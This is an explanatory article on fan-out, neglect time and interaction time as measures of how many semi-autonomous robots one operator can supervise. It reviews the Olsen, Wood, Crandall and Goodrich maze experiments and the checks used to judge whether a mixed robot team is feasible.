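# How many robots or software agents can one person supervise? Fan-out, neglect time and interaction time

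## What are fan-out, neglect time and interaction time?

Fan-out is the number of semi-autonomous robots that one person can keep working acceptably at the same time. The term comes from human-robot interaction, the study of how people direct robots and work alongside them. Since 2003, researchers in the field have estimated fan-out from two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below a chosen level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must then spend on it to restore acceptable performance. One person can supervise many robots if each has a long neglect time and a short interaction time, but only one if it needs constant steering.

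The robots discussed here work under supervisory control. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) takes its definition of the term from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. A person reads a computer's feedback and gives it commands from time to time, and the computer runs the machine in between. Control can range from teleoperation, in which the person steers continuously, for instance with a joystick and a camera picture, to full autonomy, in which the robot takes no instructions. Sheridan divided this range into ten levels, which Goodrich and Schultz's online survey of human-robot interaction, *Live Document*, reproduces. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves; at the sixth, the human has a limited time to veto it; at the tenth, the computer ignores the human.

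Neither teleoperation nor full autonomy suits most users. A teleoperated robot needs one person's full attention, and a fully autonomous one may do the wrong job. Crandall and Goodrich point out in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* that so-called fully autonomous robots often need reprogramming or re-engineering because they fail or their systems need updating.

People wanted one operator to supervise several robots largely because staff are expensive. In 2007, as Cummings and colleagues noted, the American military drones Predator and Shadow each needed a crew of two, and the armed forces wanted to invert that ratio so that one person could control several aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave a similar reason for *CODE*, its programme on cooperating aircraft. Most unmanned systems needed a dedicated pilot, a sensor operator and many analysts, which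 limited how far operations could grow. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, US civil regulations still forbid one person to fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood value autonomy only because it expands what a person can do. They use fan-out to measure how much "leverage" a robot gives to human attention.

### The neglect curve

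Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, explain the idea with a simple robot. The operator gives it a compass direction and can also set a distance, which the robot measures with an odometer. It drives until it has covered that distance or meets a rock or a tree, then stops and waits. Obstacles lie between the robot and its target, so the operator has to bring it there in several straight legs, giving a new direction at each corner. If all goes well, the robot needs no attention between corners. But it may drift into a tree, or its odometer may stop it too early or too late.

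A graph can show the robot's effectiveness, meaning the speed at which it closes on the target, against the time since the operator last attended to it. For a single leg, the graph is a step, because the robot moves at full speed and then stops. Averaged over many legs, the graph slopes down gradually, because the robot stops earlier on some legs than on others. The average effectiveness at any moment is the full speed multiplied by the share of legs on which the robot is still moving. Olsen and Goodrich call this averaged graph the characteristic neglect curve.

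Suppose the robot drives at half a metre per second and travels an average of 30 metres per command, with distances normally distributed and a standard deviation of 7.5 metres. One minute after a command, the robot is still moving in half of the cases, so its average effectiveness is half of full speed. The neglect time is therefore 60 seconds if the operator will accept half speed, but only about 41 seconds if the operator requires nine-tenths of full speed.

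The threshold is therefore a choice, and because neglect time depends on it, a neglect time is hard to interpret unless the threshold is also given. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that a high threshold gives better average performance but a shorter neglect time, while a low one lets the operator stay away longer if they accept worse performance.

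Neglect time also depends on the terrain. Olsen and Goodrich observe that a larger field with thousands more rocks and trees has the same curve if the number of obstacles per unit of area stays the same. When obstacles are denser, the robot stops sooner, so the curve drops earlier. In the example, doubling the density would roughly halve the average leg to 15 metres and the neglect time to 30 seconds. In more complex environments, sensor errors, rough ground and other vehicles also shorten neglect time.

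An earlier paper from the same university, Brigham Young in Utah, had already sketched how a robot's effectiveness changes with neglect. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (2001), Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues drew teleoperation as a nearly vertical line, because a teleoperated robot is very effective at first but useless as soon as the operator looks away. Full autonomy was a flat line, less effective at first but unaffected by neglect, and semi-autonomous robots fell in between. They also compared neglect to a communication delay. An operator who turns from robot A to robot B delays the control of robot A, just as distance delays the control of a rover on Mars, except that the operator's delay is voluntary. Methods developed for distant robots, such as giving waypoints instead of steering, could therefore also work for neglected ones.

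Those curves were sketches, but Crandall and Goodrich measured some in 120 ten-minute sessions, in which 40 people guided simulated robots through mazes. Participants used a joystick, told the robot what to do at the next intersection, or placed a series of goal markers on a map. Arithmetic problems and a second robot took their attention off the first robot for varying lengths of time. In all three schemes, performance fell as neglect and maze complexity increased. It fell sharply at once with the joystick and declined most slowly with the goal markers, as expected from the sketches.

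One weakness of the curve is that its vertical axis shows only momentary effectiveness, which is high for a robot closing on its target at full speed even if it is driving into a dead end and will have to back out. A person watching the map sees the dead end and steps in before the curve drops. This is one reason Olsen and Wood later replaced neglect time with activity time, the time a robot makes progress after a command until it either stops or receives its next command.

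### From two durations to a number of robots

Robot attention demand (RAD) is the share of the operator's time that one robot takes:

RAD = IT / (IT + NT)

What remains is free time, 1 − RAD. Fan-out (FO) is the number of such shares that fit into one person's time:

FO = 1 / RAD = (NT + IT) / IT

If redirecting the robot with a neglect time of 60 seconds takes 20 seconds, its attention demand is 20/80, or 0.25. The operator is free for the other 75% of the time, and fan-out is 1/0.25, or 4.

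If each robot needs 20 seconds of attention and can then be left alone for 60 seconds, one operator can supervise four robots. The operator attends to robots A, B, C and D for 20 seconds each and returns to A at 80 seconds, when A has been alone for exactly 60. With a fifth robot, the round would take 100 seconds and each robot would be alone for 80, which is 20 seconds too long. In Crandall and colleagues' equivalent formula, fan-out is one plus the ratio of neglect time to interaction time. The one is the robot the operator has just left, and the ratio is the number of other robots the operator can attend to before that robot needs attention again.

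The timetable works only if the robots are identical and independent, and need help in turn. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. If two robots need help at the same time, one has to wait, and the equation has no term for that wait.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching difficult tasks to robots, still uses this arithmetic. It records how long a single robot ran and how long a person had to intervene. A task with a disk ran for 2,472 seconds and needed 21 seconds of intervention, while one with a test tube ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42. At those rates, ten robots would occupy one operator for 8.5% of the time in the disk task and 30.8% in the test-tube task. The corresponding fan-out is well over a hundred robots for the disk and a little over thirty for the test tube. These are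 projections from one robot, not tests with ten, and the paper warns that such averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the waits can be.

Interaction time is harder to measure than the example suggests, because most of it is thinking, and an observer can't tell whether an operator is working out a route or daydreaming. Olsen and Goodrich therefore write their equations with interaction effort (IE), a relative substitute that they calculate from things they can measure. If neglect time and fan-out are known, then IE = NT / (FO − 1), which in the example gives 60/3, or 20. Researchers can also compare interfaces by giving the operator a side task to do in any free time, such as counting bullfinches in the trees along the robot's route. If a new interface lets the operator count more birds without slowing the robot, it demands less attention, although the count doesn't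 give the interaction time in seconds.

### What the operator does in those 20 seconds

Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction into four parts. The operator chooses a robot, recovers its context, plans what it should do, and expresses the plan as a command.

An operator with only one robot doesn't have to choose which one to attend to. With several, the operator has to look them over before choosing. Olsen and Goodrich expect the effort to grow at least with the logarithm of the number of robots, or in direct proportion to it, and faster if the operator wants the best choice. Software can make the choice by presenting each robot in turn, like a security system that cycles through its cameras, but then a robot in trouble has to wait while the operator checks others that don't need help.

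Recovering context means finding out where the robot is, what it was doing and what has gone wrong. An operator who drives a robot through a front-mounted camera sees what lies ahead but has to remember, or look up, what lies to the sides and behind. The operator forgets some of this with each switch to another robot. Mixed fleets make recovery harder because the operator must also recall what that robot can do. Automatic selection does not remove this work and may even add to it, because an operator who did not choose the robot may not know why it needs help. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that context is the largest single reason fan-out has a ceiling "regardless of robot capability". This is plausible, but they offer no measurement for it.

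Planning depends mainly on how hard the task is and how well the operator understands the robot, and very little on the number of robots. Expression means translating the plan into input the interface accepts. Here too, physically operating the controls is seldom the slowest part. For example, an operator who wants the robot on the far side of a tree has to convert that goal into headings and distances.

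So two of the four parts grow with the size of the team, and an interaction time measured with one robot cannot be applied to a team of ten. Suppose interaction time is 20 seconds with one robot, and each additional robot adds 5 seconds of looking and remembering. With three robots, interaction time is 30 seconds and fan-out is (60 + 30) / 30, or 3. With four robots, interaction time would be 35 seconds and attending to the other three would take 105 seconds, but the first robot can be left alone for only 60, so the limit falls from four robots to three even though the robots are as capable as before.

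Some tasks can't use as many robots as the operator could supervise. Two targets need no more than two robots, and robots that all start in one corner get in each other's way. For reasons like these, Goodrich and Schultz describe fan-out as an upper bound and treat it as a guideline for designers.

### When a longer neglect time does not help

The equation seems to imply that neglect time should be as long as possible. The table shows how several changes affect the example robot. For simplicity, it leaves out the effect of team size on interaction time.

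| Case | NT (s) | IT (s) | RAD | Free time | FO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 60 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Twice the obstacle density | 30 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Half the speed | 120 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 7 |
| Smarter, but slow to instruct | 120 | 60 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3 |

Halving the speed gives the best fan-out in the table because a slow robot takes longer to reach the next tree. Olsen and Wood also found higher fan-out with slower robots in their tests. But each command still moves a robot only 30 metres. If the robots stand still while they receive instructions, four fast ones cover 120 metres in an 80-second round, or 1.5 metres per second in total. Seven slow ones cover 210 metres in 140 seconds, which is also 1.5. The operator is just as busy, the owner has paid for three more robots, and the team gets no more done. With only four slow robots, the total falls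 to about 0.86 metres per second. A higher fan-out is an improvement only if each robot's work is worth as much as before. Olsen and Goodrich allow that driving slowly might be right if the task were to study the rocks and trees along the way.

A more intelligent robot can also take longer to instruct. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes a description of its world and the behaviour wanted from it in predicate logic, a formal notation. It might reason for itself and run unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator ends up with less free time than before. Since fan-out depends on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time, doubling neglect time raises fan-out only if interaction time less than doubles. In the table's last row, interaction time has tripled.

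In an extreme case that many roboticists know from their own laboratories, the finished robot runs by itself for a fair amount of time, but the designer must re-engineer and reprogram it for each improvement. Olsen and Goodrich count that work as interaction too, so the time the robot can be left alone is a small fraction of the time spent on it.

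## Did the first experiments bear out the fan-out equation?

In 2004 Olsen and Wood tested the equation by having people race simulated robots through mazes. The equation roughly held. When robots ran about three times as long per command, operators kept about three and a half times as many moving at once. It fitted poorly when operators could barely keep one robot going. The test was also incomplete, because nobody timed the interactions themselves.

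Before the races, Olsen and Wood had tried to measure neglect time on the robot alone. They put a robot at a random spot in a maze, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or stopped making progress. The times were consistently too long to fit the equation. Videotapes showed that people often redirected a robot before it failed, or gave it shorter goals than it could manage. They also lacked a good measure of how much a robot's working time overlapped with the time the operator spent on it.

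So they used activity time (AT) instead, the time a robot kept working after each command, averaged over all the robots in a session. The equation became:

FO = AT / IT

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, a paper on an interface for supervising drone fleets, still describe fan-out in these terms.

### What the new equation counts

Activity time and neglect time are related through the overlap (O), the share of the interaction time in which the robot is also working:

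AT = O × IT + NT

A car moves almost all the time its driver is steering, so its overlap is close to 1. Its neglect time is close to zero, so its activity time is about equal to its interaction time and its fan-out is about 1, meaning a person can drive only one car at a time. A factory robot stands still while an engineer sets it up, so its overlap is 0, but its fan-out is very high because it may run for months after a day of setup.

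Dividing both sides by interaction time gives FO = O + NT/IT. If the robot works throughout the interaction, fan-out is NT/IT + 1, as in the 2003 equation. If the robot stands still throughout, fan-out is NT/IT, one robot fewer.

In the earlier example, the operator kept four robots in rotation, each with a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds. If each robot keeps moving while it receives instructions, all four are moving at any moment, and AT/IT is 80/20, or 4. If each robot stops for instructions, three are moving while the fourth waits for the operator to finish, and AT/IT is 60/20, or 3. The 2003 equation gives the number of robots the operator is managing, while the 2004 equation gives the number working at any moment. The difference of one robot matters a good deal in a fleet of two but hardly at all in a fleet of thirty.

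*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) treats NT/IT + 1 as an ideal upper bound because neither version of the equation allows for delays.

### Two ways to measure fan-out

One method is to add robots until the team's performance levels off, a point Olsen and Wood call the fan-out plateau. This directly measures whether another robot gets more work done, but it takes many hours. If the plateau probably lies between 4 and 12 robots, there are nine team sizes to try. Twenty people doing a 20-minute task at each size would need 60 hours, and many realistic tasks take longer than 20 minutes. Testing fewer sizes gives a coarser answer. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) reports that performance in a simulated search-and-rescue task rose between four and eight robots and fell between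 eight and twelve. The best size could therefore be anywhere between four and twelve. Performance can also level off because the task has no work for more robots, even though the operator could handle them.

Olsen and Wood drew a plateau curve to explain the idea but did not measure one. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) nevertheless cites their user studies as evidence of a plateau at about eight robots. The fan-outs Olsen and Wood measured ranged from 0.89 to 9.09, depending on the robot, the maze and the display.

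Olsen and Wood's own method took less work, because a single session yields an estimate. They gave the operator more robots than anyone could use, checked at regular intervals how many were active, and averaged the counts. They acknowledge that the surplus robots add to the operator's mental load, which may lower the estimate. The method also counts robots that are moving to no purpose as active, which raises it.

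Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared this count with the team size that worked best. Twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze, and lost a point for every robot still inside when time ran out. Teams of four to six did best. The average number of active robots rose with team size, reaching about four when people had eight. The count therefore came close to the best team size when people had plenty of robots. It was too low for small teams, since someone with two robots can never have more than two active. Olsen and Goodrich had written in 2003 that the two methods give similar results on different scales, but published no figures comparing them.

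### The mazes, the robots and the people

Olsen and Wood generated mazes at random, with a set size, obstacle density and number of targets. The operator had to get a robot to touch every target as soon as possible. Each robot had a goal marker, a small square that the operator dragged to wherever the robot should go. The controls were the same for all three types of robot, which differed only in how they dealt with obstacles:

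- The "simple" robot heads straight for its goal and stops at the first obstacle.
- The "bounce" robot bounces off obstacles and keeps trying to get closer to the goal. It never backs up, so dead ends trap it.
- The "plan" robot sees every obstacle within a certain radius and works out the shortest route to the point on the edge of that circle nearest its goal. It plans again after every movement. It can avoid small dead ends but not ones larger than its field of view.

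Simulation made it practical to vary the robots' intelligence, since the same tests with physical machines would have needed 15 robots, five of each type. The simulated robots never crashed into anything or broke down.

Early trials ran into task saturation, where the operator could control more robots than the task could use. All the robots started in one corner, and the edge of the explored area had room for only a few. Operators kept directing the robots in front and left the rest behind. Olsen and Wood removed the crowding by spreading the robots around the edge of the maze, though they admit this is less realistic for a search.

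They had also planned to compare two displays, one showing the whole maze and one hiding every area that no robot had visited. These turned out to be two different tasks. When the whole maze was visible, people only had to plan routes to known targets, and the task saturated much sooner. When unvisited areas were hidden, people had to survey the whole maze, and finding most of the targets didn't much shorten the search for the last one, because it could be in any unexplored area. All the races used hidden mazes.

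Some saturation remained. In 18 runs with plan robots, the number of active robots climbed while people got them started and fell as the targets ran out, so an average over the whole run understates how many robots people handled at the peak. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo later counted active robots every 30 seconds while people searched five buildings for bombs with six robots. Lone operators kept an average of 3.47 robots active, and pairs kept about 4.4 active between them. With only five buildings to search, the extra active robots did little to speed up the work.

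Motivation was another problem, because the early participants were paid students who worked individually, and some didn't try to be quick. Their fan-out was often low, although videotapes showed that they could easily have done better. Olsen and Wood then put eight people in a room with identical workstations and mazes, and gave cash prizes for the first three places in each race. Fan-out became much higher and more uniform. The published figures therefore come from people hurrying to win a prize, and an operator on an ordinary shift might keep fewer robots moving.

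### The races

The test depends on interaction effort (IE), a stand-in for interaction time that Olsen and Wood calculated as activity time divided by fan-out (AT/FO). They reasoned that interaction effort should depend on the interface. If people use the same controls on equally difficult mazes, a better robot should raise activity time and fan-out in the same proportion and leave interaction effort unchanged.

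In the first competition, eight people each ran eight races, two with simple robots and three with each of the other types. Every maze had 18 robots, 10 targets and an obstacle density of 35%. A second competition was identical except that the density was 22%.

| Robot | Obstacle density | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
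| Plan | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

The paper gives no unit for the times. Its figures for interaction effort differ slightly from the ratio of the two averages, presumably because the effort was calculated race by race.

The two competitions provide the best evidence for the equation. Fan-out varied more than sixfold across them, while interaction effort stayed between 2.69 and 3.38. Within each competition, the differences in interaction effort between robot types were not statistically significant.

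Cutting the obstacle density from 35% to 22% helped the better robots most. Activity time rose by 68% for the plan robots and 45% for the bounce robots, but by only 14% for the simple ones. If every leg had ended at an obstacle, the increase should have been about 59%. The simple robots probably gained less because people gave them a series of short goals with nothing in the way, so a leg usually ended where the operator had put the marker.

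### A worse display and faster robots

For a third competition, Olsen and Wood repeated the 35% races at a lower screen resolution, 800 by 600 pixels instead of 1,600 by 1,200. The maze no longer fitted on the screen, so people had to scroll.

| Robot | Fan-out, no scrolling | Fan-out, scrolling | Effort, no scrolling | Effort, scrolling | Rise in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.12 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 46% |
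| Bounce | 2.94 | 2.47 | 2.77 | 3.47 | 25% |
| Plan | 5.11 | 3.97 | 2.88 | 3.63 | 26% |

Interaction effort went up for every robot, as expected with a worse interface. But it was no longer constant, as the simple robots took significantly more effort than the others even though the controls were the same. Olsen and Wood noticed that people with a fan-out barely above 1 stayed with a single robot and kept giving it commands, with very little planning. This different way of working explains why the effort might change, but not why it should rise. Perhaps people who followed one robot also spent time watching it finish each leg.

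A fourth competition used the same mazes and display as the first but varied the robots' speed. The last column shows the combined speed of all the moving robots, which is the speed multiplied by the fan-out.

| Robot | Speed | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort | Combined speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 2.54 | 7.21 | 3.05 | 7.6 |
| Simple | 6 | 1.21 | 3.51 | 3.09 | 7.3 |
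| Simple | 9 | 0.89 | 3.26 | 3.67 | 8.0 |
| Bounce | 3 | 4.44 | 13.54 | 3.51 | 13.3 |
| Bounce | 6 | 3.11 | 9.60 | 3.10 | 18.7 |
| Bounce | 9 | 1.97 | 5.76 | 2.94 | 17.7 |
| Bounce | 12 | 1.82 | 4.42 | 2.51 | 21.8 |
| Bounce | 15 | 1.62 | 4.04 | 2.53 | 24.3 |

Fan-out fell as speed rose, but total movement did not fall. The fastest bounce robots had the lowest fan-out of their type but covered nearly twice as much ground in total as the slowest.

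With the fastest simple robots, fan-out fell to 0.89, meaning that people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. The 2003 equation, NT/IT + 1, never gives a value below 1, but the 2004 equation can, because a robot that stops during instructions may then run for less time than the instructions took.

For the bounce robots, interaction effort also fell as speed increased, from 3.51 to about 2.5. Olsen and Wood see this as a sign that people with fewer robots in motion spend less time monitoring them and switching between them. The plan robots fit this explanation less well. At 22% density they had by far the highest fan-out, 9.09, and should have needed the most monitoring and switching, yet their interaction effort was only 2.69. Olsen and Wood suggest that a smarter robot takes over some of the problem-solving. If so, effort stayed constant in the early races partly because two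 changes happened to cancel out. People may also have worked faster when the robots did.

Crandall and Cummings measured interaction time in seconds and found that it changed little with team size. The average was 2.34 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. But they treated the time people took to choose a robot as a separate quantity, and choosing is one of the parts of interaction time that should grow with the team.

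### What a constant interaction effort proves

Interaction effort is calculated from the fan-out equation, so it can't serve as an independent check on that equation. It measures the average time between one command and the next. Suppose an operator gives N commands in a session of length T, and each command starts a period of activity with an average length of AT (activity time). The robots are then active for N × AT in total, so the average number active at any moment is N × AT / T, which Olsen and Wood recorded as fan-out. Dividing AT by this fan-out gives T/N, the session length divided by the number of commands.

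A constant interaction effort therefore means that people gave commands at about the same rate whichever robots they had. This is a real finding, because the rate could have differed if, for instance, people had thought for longer before instructing the plan robots. But it doesn't show that they needed all the time between commands. Someone who daydreams for half the session and gives half as many commands will have about half the fan-out and twice the interaction effort, and the numbers will still satisfy the equation. This is why unmotivated participants badly distorted the early results. Task saturation has a similar effect, because people with nothing useful left for a robot to do also give fewer commands.

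The measure is also noisy. In the races at 22% density, interaction effort was 26% higher for the bounce robots than for the plan robots, and Olsen and Wood did not count this as a real difference. But when scrolling raised it by 25% and 26% for the same two types, they took that as evidence of a worse interface. With eight people in a competition, a lack of statistical significance is weak evidence that two values are equal. They claimed only that interaction effort can help to compare designs, and concluded that fan-out is more complex than the equation implies, especially when fan-out is very low. A stricter test would measure interaction time independently of the equation, by timing the operator directly or using a secondary task.

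## Can fan-out be predicted from tests with a single robot?

Fan-out can be partly predicted from tests with a single robot. Crandall and colleagues measured neglect time and interaction time for individual robots, then used these times to predict how quickly a person with three robots would collect nine goals in a maze. The predictions were close in simple mazes and much too pessimistic in the hardest ones, but they ranked the teams almost correctly. Every team had three robots, so the study did not test whether the method finds the largest team one person can manage.

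The method provides interaction times, the main data missing from Olsen and Wood's maze races. It also needs no trials with teams of different sizes.

### Measuring decline and recovery

Crandall and colleagues test a robot's autonomy and its interface together, since both affect how long the robot can go without attention and how long the operator needs to instruct it. To draw a curve, they score each moment by comparing how much closer to its goal the robot has come in a short interval with how far it could have travelled at its top speed, 30 inches per second. A robot heading for the goal at full speed scores 1, a robot standing still scores 0, and one moving away scores less than 0. They remove one weakness of the original neglect curve by measuring distance along the corridors, so a robot that drives into a dead end scores badly even if it is getting closer to the goal in a straight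 line.

In the experiment, the operator works with a robot for as long as they like and clicks a button when they have finished. The computer then locks them out of that robot for a randomly chosen time, up to 60 seconds for the most autonomous robots, and gives them a secondary task. This is either a second robot or, when both robots are locked, two-digit arithmetic. When the time is up and the operator is free, the computer brings them back to the first robot. Averaging over many such cycles gives two curves:

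- The neglect impact curve shows the robot's performance from the moment the operator leaves.
- The interface efficiency curve shows its performance from the moment the operator returns. Performance may stay low or keep falling for a few seconds while the operator works out what the robot is doing. Then it climbs to a peak.

The last step is to choose the lowest acceptable performance. Neglect time is the longest the operator can stay away and still return early enough to keep the robot above that level. Interaction time is the average time participants spent on a robot after an absence of that length.

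The master's thesis *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (Crandall, 2003) describes the experiments in detail and gives figures for a robot that takes one command at a time, such as an instruction to turn left at the next intersection. In an easy maze, the robot's performance fell from 0.6 to 0.15 over 30 seconds of neglect. If the fall was steady, performance reached 0.3 after 20 seconds. An operator who accepts nothing below 0.3 and needs 3 seconds to get their bearings would then have to return after 17 seconds. If the whole interaction takes 10 seconds, fan-out is 1 + 17/10, or 2.7, which in practice means two robots.

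In a much harder maze, the performance of the same kind of robot fell from 0.42 to almost zero in about 12 seconds. At that rate it drops below 0.3 after about 3.4 seconds, barely longer than the operator needs to get their bearings. Neglect time is then close to zero, and the operator can manage only one robot.

Crandall and colleagues define neglect tolerance as the pair of neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT), because an operator with several tasks needs to know both. In the thesis, Crandall had used the term only for how performance declines during neglect.

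The curves are averages, and individual robots vary a good deal around them. In a fairly easy maze, a robot under joystick control scored 0.2 or more only about 70% of the time, even after the operator had driven it for ten seconds. In most of the other cases, it was standing still, turning on the spot or going around an obstacle. Crandall and colleagues suggest that for some jobs a designer could base the threshold on confidence instead, for instance by requiring a 90% chance that the robot won't fail.

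In this procedure, unlike in ordinary supervision, the computer decides which robot comes next, so the measured interaction time leaves out the work of choosing. Operators also can't return to a robot early, which people often did in Olsen and Wood's trials.

### Three ways to command a simulated robot

Crandall and Goodrich ran their 120 maze sessions with 40 students who had never driven the robots. Each student used two of the three control methods: the joystick, commands for the next intersection, and goal markers on a map. Crandall rated the difficulty of the mazes from 0 to 1, using the robots' sensor readings to estimate how cluttered the mazes were and how often the corridors branched. The rating was imperfect, since performance sometimes rose slightly as measured difficulty increased.

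At a difficulty of 0.35, robots with goal markers were still performing at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while robots under the other two methods were at or near zero. *Neglect Tolerant Teaming* (Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson, 2003) describes an experiment with 32 students in which joystick control failed after about half a second, because participants had to let go of the joystick to use the mouse for their other task, and the robot stopped as soon as they did.

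The joystick's one advantage was that robots reached their peak much sooner after the operator returned. Robots guided by goal markers took more than ten seconds to recover, but they kept improving for a few seconds after the operator left. A robot with a new marker first had to turn on the spot to face it, and people often moved on to their next task without waiting for it to drive off.

Interaction time also depended on how long the operator had been away. With goal markers, it was similar after absences of 20 and 40 seconds but clearly longer after 60. After a short absence, the operator often just checked that the robot was following its route. After a minute, the robot was more likely to have reached its goal and to need a new route. A designer who combines the neglect time for a long absence with the interaction time for a short one will therefore overestimate fan-out.

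With intersection commands, a robot's average performance four or five seconds after the operator returned was about the same whether it had been alone for 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Crandall concludes that people were getting their information from the display and not from memory. They still had to recover the robot's context, but a longer absence did not make this harder, at least up to half a minute.

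Difficult mazes had a larger effect. A robot that swerved around clutter could end up facing the wrong way and drive off without detecting the mistake. Operators came to distrust these robots and spent longer watching them, so interaction time rose as neglect time fell.

In an easy maze with intersection commands, average performance rose until the robot took about half of the operator's time, then fell. At a share of 0.3, performance was only slightly below its peak. Fan-out is one divided by this share, so accepting that small loss would raise it from about two robots to just over three.

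Goal markers beat intersection commands on almost every measure in the simulator. They also matched or exceeded the joystick's average performance while taking much less of the operator's time.

Few designers can run 120 sessions, so Crandall tried to reproduce the curves from a few, using data from only three people per method and heavier smoothing to fill the gaps. The resulting averages were usually within 0.2 of the full study's, and the order of the three methods stayed the same. But 0.2 is a large error when performance peaks at around 0.5 or 0.6. The small samples also came from the full study's sessions, so they are not an independent check. A few sessions may be enough to choose between interfaces, but not to decide whether a team should have three robots or four.

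### A real robot in a condemned building

Before the main study, Crandall checked the simulator by repeating a real experiment in it. Four people had driven a robot around the top floor of the university's computer science department while doing arithmetic. Automatic help with avoiding obstacles raised their average performance from 63% to 85% of the best possible. In a simulated version with seven people, the same help raised it from 84% to 93%. The gain was less than half as large because people in the simulator did well even without the help. Crandall considered the simulator good enough for studying general trends but warned against applying the measured curves to real robots.

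Crandall and colleagues then ran the secondary-task experiment with a real Pioneer robot in a condemned building, with boxes added to make it more like a maze. Eight students took part, all of whom had driven the robot through a similar interface before. The secondary task was the video game Tetris. The study compared only intersection commands and goal markers.

This time, robots with intersection commands reached a higher peak performance than those with goal markers, but their performance still fell much faster during neglect. Intersection commands therefore suit an operator who wants the best performance from each robot, while goal markers suit one who needs free time for other robots.

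Crandall and colleagues attribute the change mainly to errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. A goal marker is a point on a map, so the robot must locate itself on that map to find the marker. A robot told to turn left at the next opening needs only to detect the opening. The simulated robots had perfect sensors and moved exactly as instructed, so position errors never arose.

The explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their participants and secondary tasks. Crandall and colleagues advise measuring the curves with people who have the same skills as the eventual operators. Because the ranking of two control methods changed between the simulator and the building, a fan-out calculated from simulated robots could easily be wrong for real ones.

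### Checking whether a mixed team is feasible

The ordinary fan-out formula gives one number for a team of identical robots. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues ask whether each robot can go without attention long enough for the operator to deal with all the others:

NT of each robot ≥ sum of the ITs of all the other robots

Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, an earlier version of part of the same work, instead require that the robots' attention shares, IT / (IT + NT), add up to no more than 1. The two checks can disagree, as in this team of three:

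| Robot | NT (s) | IT (s) | Attention share | ITs of the other two (s) | NT long enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 0.143 | 25 | Yes |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.333 | 20 | Yes |
| C | 20 | 10 | 0.333 | 25 | No |

The operator cannot serve both of the other robots before robot C needs attention again, because serving them takes 25 seconds and robot C can be left for only 20. This is true even though the attention shares add up to 0.81, which suggests that the operator has almost a fifth of their time to spare.

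The neglect-time check assumes that the operator attends to each robot once per round, while the attention-share check assumes that the operator can visit the robots in whatever order works. One order that works here is C, B, C, A, repeated every 45 seconds. Robot C is alone for 15 seconds and then for 10, A for 35, and B for exactly 30. One person can therefore manage the team, but without the spare time that the attention shares suggest, because they visit A and C before either needs it. If a visit to A or C overruns by even a second, B is alone for too long.

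Attention shares can also add up to less than 1 when no order of visits would keep every robot working. Suppose robot D has a neglect time of 100 seconds and an interaction time of 40, while robot E has 20 and 10. Their shares add up to 0.62, but each visit to D leaves E alone for 40 seconds, twice as long as it can go without attention. The operator could manage both only by interrupting each visit to D halfway through and returning later to finish it, which also takes time.

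A team that passes the neglect-time check always passes the attention-share check too. With identical robots, both checks give the same answer as the ordinary fan-out formula.

Like the ordinary formula, neither check includes waiting. Both also treat the times as fixed. But Nehme and Cummings (2007) point out in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that in a mixed team, the time lost in switching may depend on which two vehicles the operator is switching between. If so, one interaction time per robot isn't enough, because C would need a different amount of time after A than after B.

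### Predicting how a team of three will perform

A lower threshold frees the operator's time but reduces the robot's average performance. To predict a team's performance, Crandall and colleagues consider every combination of thresholds that one operator could keep up with and select the combination with the highest total performance. This assumes that operators divide their attention in the best possible way and that each robot's work is independent of the others'.

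They tested this with two kinds of simulated robot. One took commands about what to do at the next intersection. The other needed only a marker placed somewhere in the maze, and then built its own map and planned a route, guessing the way through unexplored areas. Each robot had its own goal, and the mazes had three levels of difficulty, set by the number of dead ends. The curves came from thirteen people, who each did six five-minute sessions. The secondary tasks were arithmetic and controlling a second robot.

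From these curves, Crandall and colleagues predicted completion times for the four possible teams of three, from three intersection-command robots to three route-planning ones. The calculation gives a team's performance as a fraction of the maximum, and they converted this fraction into an average speed per robot. In a team at 0.5, for example, each robot would average 15 inches per second. They then divided the average distance each robot had to travel by this speed to get the completion time.

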